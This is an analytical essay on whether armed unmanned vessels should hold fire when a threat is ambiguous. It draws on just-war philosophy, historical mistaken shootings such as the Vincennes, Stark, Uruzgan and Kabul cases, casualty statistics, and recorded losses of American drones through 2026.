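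Kasher and Yadlin's other reasons still apply. A state must defend its people, and they feared that restraint would encourage terrorists to hide among civilians. Attackers could learn to approach the patrol boat in fishing boats. Margalit and Walzer replied that armies should include such risks in their planning. This is easier to accept when the expected losses are patrol boats, as long as losing them does not leave people exposed.

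### Whether the machine matters for its own sake

The claim that current weapons have no life at stake is hard to dispute. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Nathan Wood quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey as saying that military robots are closer to a washing machine than to a science-fiction Terminator.

But a boat can be worth protecting without being alive. In a footnote, Wood concedes that losing an expensive machine probably matters morally, because the money for a replacement could have helped people elsewhere. A government that saved the price of a patrol boat could in principle spend it on hospitals and save more than four lives. In practice, the money navies save rarely goes to hospitals. The argument would also justify killing to protect any sufficiently valuable property, which few people would accept. Wood thinks a machine's value will arguably not exceed that of a human life.

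The machine might also carry codes or sensors that an enemy could use after capturing it. This is a better reason to protect it, but a navy can often deal with the danger by having the boat erase its data or scuttle itself.

### Protecting the machine for people's sake

The best case for letting the patrol boat fire early depends on the people it protects. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, a study of unmanned naval vessels, Robert Sparrow and the military ethicist George Lucas (2016) accept that such vessels may be obliged to take extra precautions, such as surfacing to identify a target. But they give two reasons to limit these precautions, military necessity and the danger to friendly forces relying on the vessel.

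A machine's only value is its usefulness, so Luban's objection to valuing soldiers as military "assets" does not apply to it. Some officers say soldiers' lives count for more than civilians' because soldiers are also assets. Luban calls this double counting, because it adds a soldier's usefulness to the soldier's worth as a person, but counts civilians only once.

Luban's other objection does apply. If we count the lives the patrol boat might save later, we must also count what the people it might kill could have done for others. One of the four could be a surgeon, or a parent whose death would ruin several other lives. Luban thinks such speculation is make-believe and should be left out on both sides. So the argument from dependence is strongest when particular people face a particular danger.

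When a crewed ship is close behind the patrol boat, the human-life exception already covers the danger. A boat clearing mines from a channel that a troopship will use tomorrow is a harder case. Its loss could kill hundreds of people if the troopship sailed anyway, but if the navy could delay the ship or send another minesweeper, the loss would cause a day's delay and some expense. A reasonable exception would let the boat fire early only if its loss would leave people in danger before anyone could warn or protect them.

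Someone could also argue that losing machines prolongs a war, and that longer wars kill more people. Losing one patrol boat would rarely have this effect, but applying a strict hold-fire rule to a whole fleet might, if the enemy learned that a boat full of explosives could reach any unmanned vessel unopposed. This objection is serious, and its strength depends on how many vessels a navy would lose and how those losses would affect the war.

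It also assumes that the navy's victory would be good. Luban notes that whether a military asset counts as a moral plus depends on whether its side's cause is just, and governments on both sides of a war usually believe theirs is. Walzer, in *Response*, his reply to Luban, guesses that most people who discuss risk in war are thinking only about their own side. Few people would accept that the patrol boat's usefulness justified killing the four fishermen on suspicion if the boat belonged to the enemy and the fishermen were their own countrymen.

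Bradley Strawser's paper on drones, *Moral Predators* (2010), might seem to support protecting the machine. It argues that commanders must not order people to take potentially lethal risks unless the risk helps achieve a worthwhile goal in a way that safer means cannot. It concludes that militaries fighting for a just cause have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft when these work as well as crewed ones.

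This principle protects the person who receives the order, so it does not directly protect equipment. If anything, it favours moving danger from sailors to machines, and a commander who lets the patrol boat sink exposes no sailor to unnecessary risk. A navy still has reasons of cost and readiness not to waste boats, but these are much weaker than a duty to keep someone alive.

Strawser's principle could count indirectly against the strict hold-fire rule. Suppose an unmanned boat that cannot shoot first is useless in a strait, so the navy sends a crewed boat instead. The sailors would face a danger that a less restricted machine could have spared them, and they might shoot the fishermen anyway. Supporters of the rule need to show that machines under it would still be useful enough to replace crews.

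### If a robot can take risks, why should it kill?

Wood, then a philosopher at Ghent University, thinks a military willing to sacrifice its robots would rarely need them to kill. He grants the main claims that Arkin and others make for military robots, including that they will aim better than soldiers and can move closer to check a target without risking a life. He argues that such a robot could shoot an enemy in the leg, and that leaving an enemy too wounded to fight is enough for victory. Wood also quotes a proposal by the engineer John Canning for a machine that would take a soldier's rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces.

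Wood argues from this that a robot designed to kill when it could disable would probably fall under Additional Protocol I's ban on weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". States must review new weapons before using them, so he puts the burden on governments to show that lethal robots have a real military advantage and that the robots must make the lethal decision themselves. If they don't need to, they could ask a person for permission to kill and use only non-lethal force if nobody answered. Wood accepts that some civilians or friendly troops might die because of this limit, but he expects fewer deaths overall.

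This goes further than the strict hold-fire rule, because it would stop a machine from choosing to kill even a positively identified enemy. But it also allows too much. A robot that shot a fisherman in the knee would still have attacked an innocent person, and he might bleed to death before anyone reached him. Rules for the patrol boat should therefore treat any gunshot aimed at people as lethal force.

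Wood's arguments also face good objections. Wounding four attackers may not stop a boat that is already on course, and a bullet that sets off its explosives will kill them all. His legal argument is doubtful too. The older treaties he cites ban bullets that explode or flatten inside the body, but the patrol boat's gun could fire the same lawful ammunition as a sailor's. Wood admits that his argument from necessity fails if lethal robots are more effective, though he would still require governments to prove that they are.

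His permission system also has a gap. To avoid delays, he would let a person give a machine blanket permission to use whatever force it judged appropriate. If an officer could do this at the start of a patrol, the boat would be almost as free to kill as it would be without the system. The system would have much effect only if each permission were limited to a particular threat.

Wood's argument does show that supporters of armed robots cannot treat the robots as expendable only when it is convenient. If they defend the patrol boat because it can safely be lost, they should also explain why it needs to kill in each situation where they want it to. When an ambiguous contact threatens only the boat, they can offer little justification for killing beyond the boat's value.

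### Whether better conduct is enough

Sparrow (2016), a philosopher at Monash University, argues in *Robots and respect* that a robot could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do and still be wrong to use. Soldiers who negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend themselves by saying that others kill three. He argues that morality may demand perfection where innocent lives are concerned, even though people seldom achieve it.

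Sparrow's deeper objection builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that people must treat even their enemies as persons. A sailor who fires on the small boat has at least decided that these four people should die. When an autonomous weapon fires, Sparrow suggests, no one may have made that decision, and this seems profoundly disrespectful.

Sparrow sees the weakness in this argument. The machine may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launched it does the killing. Missile crews also kill people they know nothing about, and most people do not think this makes every missile immoral. He therefore turns to social convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt, and societies partly decide what counts as contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots killing people, and says that exposing people to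 death by robot treats them "like vermin". He concedes that this case is weaker than many critics would like, but thinks it is enough to support a ban.

Vincent Müller takes the opposite view in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016). He argues that regulation can deal with the problems of law and responsibility, so the weapons should be judged by whether they do more good than harm. He expects them to reduce suffering in war, partly because, as Joseph Dyer put it, armed robots "can fire second". This is a good argument for someone who mainly counts deaths, but it doesn't address Sparrow's claim that counting deaths doesn't settle the matter.

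A better reply uses Sparrow's own standard, that it matters what an act expresses. A navy that lets an expensive boat sink because the four people might be fishermen shows considerable respect for them. But this defends only holding fire. Sparrow's objection applies in full if the machine later kills someone when it returns fire.

Sparrow also gives a reason to doubt that a machine can detect its own uncertainty, as the hold-fire rule requires. He argues that recognising a moral question as difficult takes the same judgement as answering it. Designers can reduce this problem by making the boat hold fire unless it detects a hostile act, such as gunfire. The boat would then not need to detect its own uncertainty, though it could still mistake a flare for a shot.

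Opponents of autonomous weapons have another reason to be wary of the strict hold-fire rule: it could make the weapons respectable. A government could advertise a boat that would let itself be sunk rather than shoot a fisherman, and use it to win acceptance for autonomous weapons in general. Sparrow's case for a ban depends on widely shared revulsion, so it would weaken if people got used to machines that killed with restraint. The worry is realistic, because the United States argued against a ban partly on similar grounds in its 2018 paper.

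But refusing the rule so that the weapons keep looking bad would leave people exposed to machines that shoot to save themselves. A Lawfare article objected to a similar idea, that states should keep their soldiers at risk so that leaders are slower to use force. It called this "illegitimate hostage-taking" because it pressures politicians by refusing technology that could spare soldiers and civilians. Here the hostages would be the fishermen. Sacrificing their safety might be easier to defend if it made a ban likely, but in November 2026 governments could not even agree to negotiate one.

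## How many mistaken shootings come from fear for one's own life

The moral case for the strict hold-fire rule is that a machine has no life to protect. How many people the rule would spare depends on how often soldiers shoot harmless people because they are afraid of dying. A machine that can risk waiting would avoid those mistakes, but it could still make mistakes caused by bad information or a wrong first guess.

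Nobody has counted mistaken shootings by motive. The closest evidence is a 2018 paper for the research organisation CNA by Larry Lewis, who spent years studying civilian casualties for the US military. He attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops fire at civilians they mistake for fighters. Most of the others were bystanders near a real target. The hold-fire rule would do little to protect bystanders, so it would have had little effect on about half of these casualties.

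*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, adds that troops often misidentified civilians when acting in self-defence, because they mistook innocent behaviour for hostile intent. That seems to favour the rule, but soldiers who fire in self-defence may be protecting the people beside them, and the human-life exception would let a machine fire to protect them too.

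### When the shooters were in danger

In Iraq, soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys shot drivers who came too close or failed to stop. The military calls these escalation-of-force incidents, because troops are supposed to escalate from signals and warning shots to lethal fire. According to Lewis's report for the Joint Staff, they were the main cause of noncombatant casualties during the insurgency, with more than 500 in the first half of 2005.

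The best-known case came that March, when US soldiers on the Baghdad airport road fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released. They wounded her and killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer who was bringing her home. The US investigation found that the soldiers had followed their rules. Italian investigators disagreed and reported that stress and inexperience had probably led some of the soldiers to fire instinctively.

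US forces in Iraq changed their guidance and tactics in mid-2005, with some success, but the lessons did not reach Afghanistan. *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reports 95 shootings there at checkpoints and from convoys between the summer of 2009 and March 2010, in which American and NATO troops killed 30 people and wounded 80. General Stanley McChrystal, their commander, told troops that they had shot "an amazing number of people". In a fuller version of his remarks, published in Talking Points Memo's *Candor*, he said he knew of no case in which the vehicle had held a bomb or weapons, and that many had held families.

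If even 3 percent of the people in these shootings had been attackers, finding none among 95 would have been unlikely. The figure has limits, since nobody can count the bombers who turned back at a warning shot and McChrystal was speaking only of cases he knew about, but it suggests that troops greatly overestimated the danger from any one car. A NATO spokesman told Oppel that people in these incidents were more likely to be confused than dangerous. *New Afghan Strategies Put to the Test* (Harper's, 2010) reports that a few weeks later troops in a convoy fired on a speeding bus that had come too close, killing four passengers, and that NATO admitted an error of judgment.

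McChrystal did not blame the soldiers, who he said were in danger and had to decide very quickly in unclear situations. A machine alone at a checkpoint could let the car drive up and stop, but the soldiers were rarely alone. A bomb that killed the gunner would probably have killed others in the convoy too, so a robot guarding the same convoy could have fired under the human-life exception. The rule would have prevented these shootings only if machines had replaced everyone within range of the suspected bomb.

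Some self-defence shootings happened at longer range. In May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, once from near that spot, and one of the four seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. According to the CNA paper, it killed one girl and wounded four other young people, aged 6 to 17, who were cutting grass for their animals. The apparent weapon was a sickle, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers' fear for themselves probably mattered, and so did their expectation of another attack after a week of them. An unmanned post under the hold-fire rule would have kept watching.

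The rule would not have helped in Deh Rawud. In July 2002 the crew of an American AC-130 gunship saw gunfire from the ground in central Afghanistan, fired back in self-defence and hit a wedding party. Afghan officials said the guests had been shooting in celebration. A machine could have mistaken that gunfire for a hostile act, in which case the rule would no longer have restricted it from firing.

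The worst case at sea happened on July 3, 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14, warned it repeatedly by radio, got no answer and fired two missiles. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

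Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, cites an analyst who blames confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs. The captain had provisionally decided that the aircraft was hostile, and he set aside the possibility of an airliner even though members of the crew raised it. These explanations are compatible. The captain had a crew of hundreds to protect and a few minutes to decide, so it was dangerous to wait for evidence that he was wrong, whereas a ship with nobody aboard could have let the aircraft fly over.

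In January 2020, Iran had just fired missiles at American bases in Iraq and expected retaliation when an air-defence crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators blamed the crew's failure to realign its radar after moving it, and a lost connection to headquarters. Here, too, the crew was in danger, but an unmanned launcher with the same misaligned radar would have received the same wrong data.

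The case closest to the patrol boat's happened in July 2012, when a security team on the US Navy refuelling ship Rappahannock fired a machine gun at a fishing boat off Dubai, killing an Indian fisherman and wounding three others. The Navy said the boat had ignored warnings and kept approaching, but the survivors said they had received no warning.

### What fear does in experiments

Fear is easier to separate from haste, exhaustion and bad information in experiments than in real shootings. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had police officers decide whether to shoot on-screen suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. In some rounds, a small cannon fired plastic pellets at the officers. According to Heller, this threat nearly doubled the share of wrong decisions, to almost 20 percent, meaning that officers shot about one in five surrendering suspects.

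If the threat doubled the errors, about half of the errors under threat would have happened without it. This estimate is a very rough guide to combat, where soldiers risk death rather than a sting. Katherine Gamble and colleagues found a similar effect in infantry soldiers, who shot at more targets, both friendly and hostile, under high stress. The researchers attributed this to a desire for self-preservation.

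Heller collects other causes that have little to do with danger. In one experiment, 49 minutes of tiring mental work made soldiers 16 percent more likely to shoot the wrong target. In another, students holding a gun were more likely to think other people were holding guns too. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged the same aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received information about it. Trained naval officers assessing approaching aircraft in a simulator ignored base rates (how common real threats are) and remembered mainly the evidence that supported their conclusion. Their experience made almost no difference to these errors.

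Heller uses these results to argue that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers, but only some of the results support a rule about self-preservation. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, but its designers can still give it a poor estimate of how common attackers are, and its software can give too much weight to whatever its sensors detect first.

### After the 2009 restrictions

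McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009 and issued tighter rules, mainly on air strikes. Afghan and international forces killed nearly 600 civilians that year, 28 percent fewer than in 2008, according to United Nations figures reported by Amnesty International (2010). Air strikes caused 359 of these deaths and night raids 98. Oppel reports that deaths from air attacks had fallen by more than a third.

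Deaths from NATO bombing continued to fall, and were 64 percent lower in the first half of 2010 than a year earlier, according to UN figures in the Los Angeles Times (2010). The military's totals differed from the UN's but showed the same trend. Its count of deaths caused by jets fell from 54 to 19, even though the number of air strikes had risen in recent months.

The UN's count of deaths from shootings at checkpoints and from convoys barely changed, from 41 in 2008 to 36 in 2009. *Shootings of Afghans on Rise at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reports that by May 2010 these shootings had risen sharply and become the main way foreign troops killed or injured civilians. They ranked first partly because air strikes were killing fewer people.

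The most likely explanation is that the new rules did not restrict self-defence. McChrystal asked for "courageous restraint" but told troops that nothing had limited their right or responsibility to defend themselves. They could wait before calling in a bomb on a house, but a soldier who waited before firing on a car might die. This is fairly good evidence for the hold-fire idea, because restraint worked only where waiting was safe. However, since the 2009 rules still allowed troops to fire in self-defence, they were not a test of a ban on doing so.

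Whether the rules led to more soldiers' deaths is disputed. The Washington Times (2013) reported that US deaths rose faster than troop numbers in 2009 and 2010, and that some analysts blamed the rules. The newspaper conceded that a link was hard to confirm, since more raids and more Taliban bombs surely explained more of the deaths, but noted that the rules had reduced the air and artillery strikes that protect troops in raids and ambushes. Lewis's report for the Joint Staff describes the effort to reduce casualties as a "win-win", with no apparent harm to the mission or rise in friendly losses.

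Neither side proves its case. The critics rely mostly on timing, which is confounded because the extra troops went into Taliban-held areas. Lewis had access to military data, but the public report gives no figures for friendly losses. The dispute matters less for a patrol boat operating alone, because no sailor can die as a result of its holding fire. It matters a great deal for an armed drone that soldiers have called for help, because the human-life exception would have to let the drone protect them as air support did.

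### When the operators were safe

People who operate weapons from a safe distance also shoot civilians by mistake, which they should rarely do if fear for oneself were the main problem. Two well-documented American strikes show how it happens.

On February 21, 2010, a US Special Forces team waiting for daylight in Uruzgan province learned that insurgents planned to attack. A Predator drone crew in Nevada saw two vehicles driving towards the team and assumed they were the enemy. A third joined them. For about three and a half hours, the crew watched the vehicles change direction, stop for prayers and move off until they were about 12 km from the team. Analysts watching the same video reported children, but the Predator crew did not tell the troops. Helicopters then fired missiles and rockets, and stopped when the pilots saw people in bright clothing running from the vehicles.

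The strike killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the drone crew's reports "inaccurate and unprofessional", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless, and that command posts in Afghanistan had failed to analyse what was happening. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two others.

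The drone crew was in no danger, but their desire to protect the soldiers on the ground was enough to make them interpret everything as preparation for an attack. The ground commander, who was in some danger, let the situation develop for hours, which McHale called tactical patience. This didn't help, because the people with the best view spent those hours confirming what they already believed. The hold-fire rule would also have allowed an autonomous drone with the same beliefs to fire, since it would have been firing to protect people.

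The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021 followed the same pattern. Three days earlier a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans, and commanders expected another attack. Intelligence had led them to look for a white Toyota Corolla. Drone operators followed one for about eight hours while its driver ran errands and loaded water containers. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The military at first called the strike self-defence.

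Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike, found no violation of law and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Heller notes that the operators had discounted the aid group's presence at one of the locations and the unexpected movement of people in the courtyard. Said recommended that future strike teams include someone assigned to challenge the team's assumptions. Requiring the drone to accept its own destruction would not have prevented these errors.

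Lewis also used classified data to compare drones with crewed aircraft across the whole Afghan war zone. The CNA paper reports that drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents. It attributes this to how the military used the drones, with complicated chains of command and poor information sharing, and suggests that precise weapons and good cameras had made commanders careless about procedure. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes the original finding, which is more specific. A drone strike was about ten times as likely to harm civilians as one by a crewed aircraft, but the strikes that did so harmed about as many people whichever aircraft carried them out.

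Outsiders cannot check this result, and Lewis warns that it belongs to one period and one setting. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, doubted that the comparison covered the full range of drone missions. Drones may have had the harder targets. Opinio Juris' *Do drones cause fewer civilian casualties than traditional combat?* (2013) cites much better figures from Pakistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose estimates of civilian deaths were usually the highest, counted 4 civilians among at least 308 people killed in about 65 drone strikes there between January 2012 and July 2013. But this measures civilians as a share of the dead rather than per strike, and it comes with no figures for crewed aircraft over the same villages.

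The comparison is also weaker evidence about fear than it first seems. The Taliban had few weapons that could reach a jet at altitude, so many of the pilots were nearly as safe as the drone crews. Lewis's figures do show that taking people out of danger doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes.

### A rough estimate

The UN's figures for 2009 allow a crude estimate. Checkpoint and convoy shootings caused 36 of nearly 600 deaths, or about 6 percent. If roughly half of all the deaths came from misidentification, as Lewis found for US forces, these shootings made up about 12 percent of deaths from misidentification. Soldiers on night raids were also in danger, and adding all 98 deaths from those raids raises the figure to about 45 percent. That is too high, because some of the victims were bystanders and some of the soldiers fired on orders rather than out of fear.

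People would have made some of these mistakes even if they had been in no danger themselves, about half if the police experiment is a guide. On that estimate, fear for one's own life caused between 6 and 22 percent of misidentification deaths. The true figure could be higher, because the calculation leaves out air strikes called in by frightened ground troops. It could also be lower, because many of the soldiers were afraid for their comrades as well as themselves. For Afghanistan in 2009, the evidence supports little more than the conclusion that such fear caused a minority of these deaths, possibly a small one.

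The share of mistaken shootings that come from fear for one's own life was probably much larger in Iraq in early 2005, since checkpoints and convoys were the main source of casualties there. The share depends more on the job than on the war. Soldiers who guard something and must judge whoever approaches make many of their mistakes under personal threat, while aircrews looking for targets make few. The hold-fire rule would therefore do more good on armed patrol boats and sentry robots, which do guard work, than on strike drones.

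### Machines that see the wrong thing

Critics of autonomous weapons expect the machines' main fault to be failing to tell civilians from fighters. If they are right, removing fear would eliminate a human cause of mistaken shootings but would not fix this fault. The American Patriot system, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists among older weapons with autonomous functions, supports their argument because it shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

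The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 23. The Patriot system classified it as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading for the battery itself. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, and the Patriot crew, wrongly believing they were in danger, fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. British investigators blamed several things, including the Patriot's very broad criteria for recognising such missiles and a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment.

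On April 2 a different battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning from Baghdad and killed its pilot. According to the CNA paper, an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system did not match that report to its own track and classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the launchers to operating mode without having examined the track, and the system fired automatically seconds later.

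A hold-fire rule would probably not have prevented either shooting, because the Patriot registered a missile both times, not an ambiguous contact. Navies and air-defence units will also want their machines to shoot at missiles freely, since this normally kills nobody, but how safe that is depends on how well the machine recognises missiles.

People are harder to classify than aircraft. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues that telling a fighter from a civilian means judging intention from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. It says people can do this because they identify with other people, but a machine programmed in advance cannot. It also doubts that armies would keep such weapons to easy settings. Defenders of cluster munitions described lawful strikes on lone targets in the desert, but armies used the munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon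 in 2006.

Heller answers that soldiers are much worse at reading people than this assumes. Test subjects often mistake fear for sadness and sadness for anger, and a bomber crew or a drone operator can't see faces at all. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that how well a machine can tell lawful targets from protected ones depends on the task. A machine can easily find a large red cross on a roof. One that refused to fire at listed hospitals would have spared the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, where an American gunship killed dozens of people in 2015 after its crew mistook the building for a Taliban position. The article acknowledges that a checkpoint sentry would need far more sophisticated judgement.

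Holding fire when in doubt answers part of the critics' case, because if the patrol boat can't tell whether fishermen are a threat, the navy risks losing a boat instead of killing them. The critics' objection still applies to every shot the rule permits. The boat could mistake celebratory gunfire for an attack, or wrongly conclude that a crewed ship is under threat, and the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes were mistakes of that second kind. The objection also applies to weapons that search for targets. Branka Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that concerns about AI-assisted targeting stopped seeming speculative in 2026, after a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people. A rule about a machine's self-defence doesn't apply to that strike, whatever part software played in it.

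Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, thinks a person should stay in charge of the decision to fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Modern War Institute at West Point, 2026), he describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

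Ramos argues that a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He says soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which, while software only compares patterns. He thinks autonomous weapons might do well in the open ocean or at high altitude, but not in close combat on the ground. He would let AI combine the sensor feeds and flag contradictions, and thinks this might have changed the outcome in 2009.

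The story is awkward evidence for human judgement. Ramos, an experienced officer with several sources of information, got it wrong, and he doesn't say that fear was the reason. Every source agreed, so he had no cause to doubt them. He did take responsibility, telling his commander at once that the decision had been his. The story also supports his modest proposal for software that looks for contradictions, which is close to what Said recommended after Kabul. His open-ocean exception doesn't fit a patrol boat near a fishing ground well, since the difficulty there is working out what four people intend.

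### When holding fire cost lives

Crews have also made the opposite mistake of not firing at a real threat. On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet approached the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Iraqi pilots often flew there to attack tankers, and US crews did not expect trouble from them. The Stark's crew tracked the jet and radioed it twice to ask who it was. The pilot fired two Exocet missiles, which killed 37 sailors. The crew never fired, and the ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby. Iraq called the attack a mistake.

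Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation found that the rules of engagement had given the captain, Glenn Brindel, all the authority he needed to defend the ship. Sharp blamed Brindel and his officers for failing to use it. So the sailors died because the people in charge had decided that the jet was harmless and did not change their minds in time, not because of an order to wait. The captain of the Vincennes later failed to change his mind in a similar way.

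The strict hold-fire rule would not have applied to the Stark, which had about 200 people aboard. It would apply to an unmanned frigate in the same place, but that ship could still have turned on its Phalanx gun and shot at the missiles. If the gun had missed, the navy would have lost a ship but no sailors. The decision is harder for an unmanned escort sailing beside the Stark, because saving the 37 people who died on the Stark might have required it to fire at a jet that had not yet attacked and whose pilot had a plausible reason to be there.

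After the attack, the US Navy revised its rules for the Gulf and pressed captains to act on hostile intent instead of waiting to be hit. The Vincennes shot down Flight 655 less than fourteen months later.

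## What follows when an unmanned system is lost

Under the strict hold-fire rule, attackers would sink or capture some patrol boats, but unlike the attack on the Stark, these losses would kill nobody aboard. No government has publicly adopted the rule, but several have lost unmanned systems to rivals, and their responses give some idea of what would follow. Most of those machines carried no weapon that could have stopped the attack, so they could not shoot first either.

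### Losses since 2011

In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone, almost intact. The United States said its operators had lost control of the aircraft, while Iran said it had taken control electronically. According to press reports at the time, American officials considered a raid to recover or destroy the drone but decided it was not worth the risk of a clash. President Obama asked for it back. Iran refused, and later displayed what it called copies. When Israel shot down an Iranian drone in 2018, Israeli officers said its design came from the RQ-170.

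In 2016, China seized an American underwater drone worth about $150,000 that carried unclassified equipment for measuring the sea. The crew of a nearby American survey ship asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese sailors took it anyway. China returned it soon afterward.

Iran tried something similar twice in 2022, and nobody fired either time. Both incidents involved the Saildrone, a small unmanned boat that carries sensors and no weapons. According to gCaptain, a shipping news site, American forces saw an Iranian support ship towing one in the Persian Gulf on the night of August 29. The patrol ship Thunderbolt and a helicopter responded, and about four hours later the Iranians dropped the tow line and left. According to Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts, Iran said the drone had lost its navigation link and the ship towed it to prevent an accident. Days later an Iranian warship in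 the Red Sea took two more Saildrones aboard. It gave them back the next day, without their cameras, after two American destroyers arrived.

In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone worth $130 million and displayed the wreckage. President Trump approved air strikes but then cancelled them, saying they would have killed about 150 people and been disproportionate. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg quotes Trump's explanation that "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference. Lin-Greenberg also compares two Russian losses over the Turkish border in 2015. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a drone in October, but when Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

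In March 2023, Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea until one struck the drone's propeller. The operators brought the drone down in the water, and American officials said they had erased its sensitive software. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released the video and continued its drone flights, though reportedly farther south. Russia decorated the pilots. Russia therefore faced almost no penalty for the collision and may have pushed American drones somewhat farther away.

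The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have repeatedly shot down Reaper drones and often filmed the wreckage. The Washington Times (2026) reports 17 drones lost in nine years, whereas *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) reports more than 20 lost in 2024 and 2025 alone, a figure that may include Houthi claims the United States never confirmed. The United States did not respond to each loss separately, and it was already bombing Yemen over attacks on shipping when several Reapers were shot down in the spring of 2025.

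The war between the United States and Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has destroyed many more. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October. Forty-nine had no crew, including 45 Reapers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), some of the Reapers crashed because their operators lost the communications link. Because the two countries are at war, it is rarely possible to tell which American strike was a response to which loss.

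Several incidents at sea that September are easier to compare. On September 6, The New Region reported, Iran said it had attacked an American drone boat that was trying to enter a "protected area" of the Strait of Hormuz. Within days Iran had also captured a Dive-LD, an underwater survey drone, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*. The United States said the Dive-LD had malfunctioned and held nothing sensitive, and announced no retaliation. In the same week Iran twice fired ballistic missiles at a crewed American warship and missed. Nobody on the warship was hurt, but US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, responded by destroying five Iranian oil tankers, according to its *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026).

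An incident a week later does not fit this pattern. Toropin (2026), in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*, reported that American forces had opened fire on two small boats whose crews were trying to take a Saildrone. Iranian media had just reported an attack on two fishing boats off the same coast, with several fishermen missing. An Iranian official cited in Xinhua's *2 fishing boats targeted in drone attack off Iran's southern coast* (2026) said the attack happened near Larak Island, in the strait. These are probably two accounts of the same attack. No public evidence shows whether the people aboard were Revolutionary Guards in fishing boats, fishermen trying to tow home something valuable they had found, or fishermen who happened to be nearby.

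The American military has long said that the Saildrone's technology is commercially available and not sensitive. If the two accounts match, the United States may have killed several fishermen to keep a machine it could have done without.

In early December Iran said that it had captured a Corsair, a larger American drone boat worth more than $1.5 million, according to state-run Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026). Such claims need checking, since an American official denied in September that a video shared by Iran showed a Saildrone in flames (Barrett, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, 2026).

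### What the owner loses

Replacement price is the easiest cost to estimate, and it varies widely. A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, so the 45 lost in the Iran war come to more than $1.3 billion. That sum would buy nearly 900 Corsairs at Iran's valuation.

A machine's price can understate the loss when nobody makes the machine any more. The Washington Times reported in June 2026 that there was no active production line for Reapers and no funded plan to replace them. In September Lieutenant General Chris Niemi, who oversees the modernisation of the US Air Force, said that replacing them would take years, according to Janes (2026). A navy can treat a patrol boat as expendable only if it can get a replacement before it needs one.

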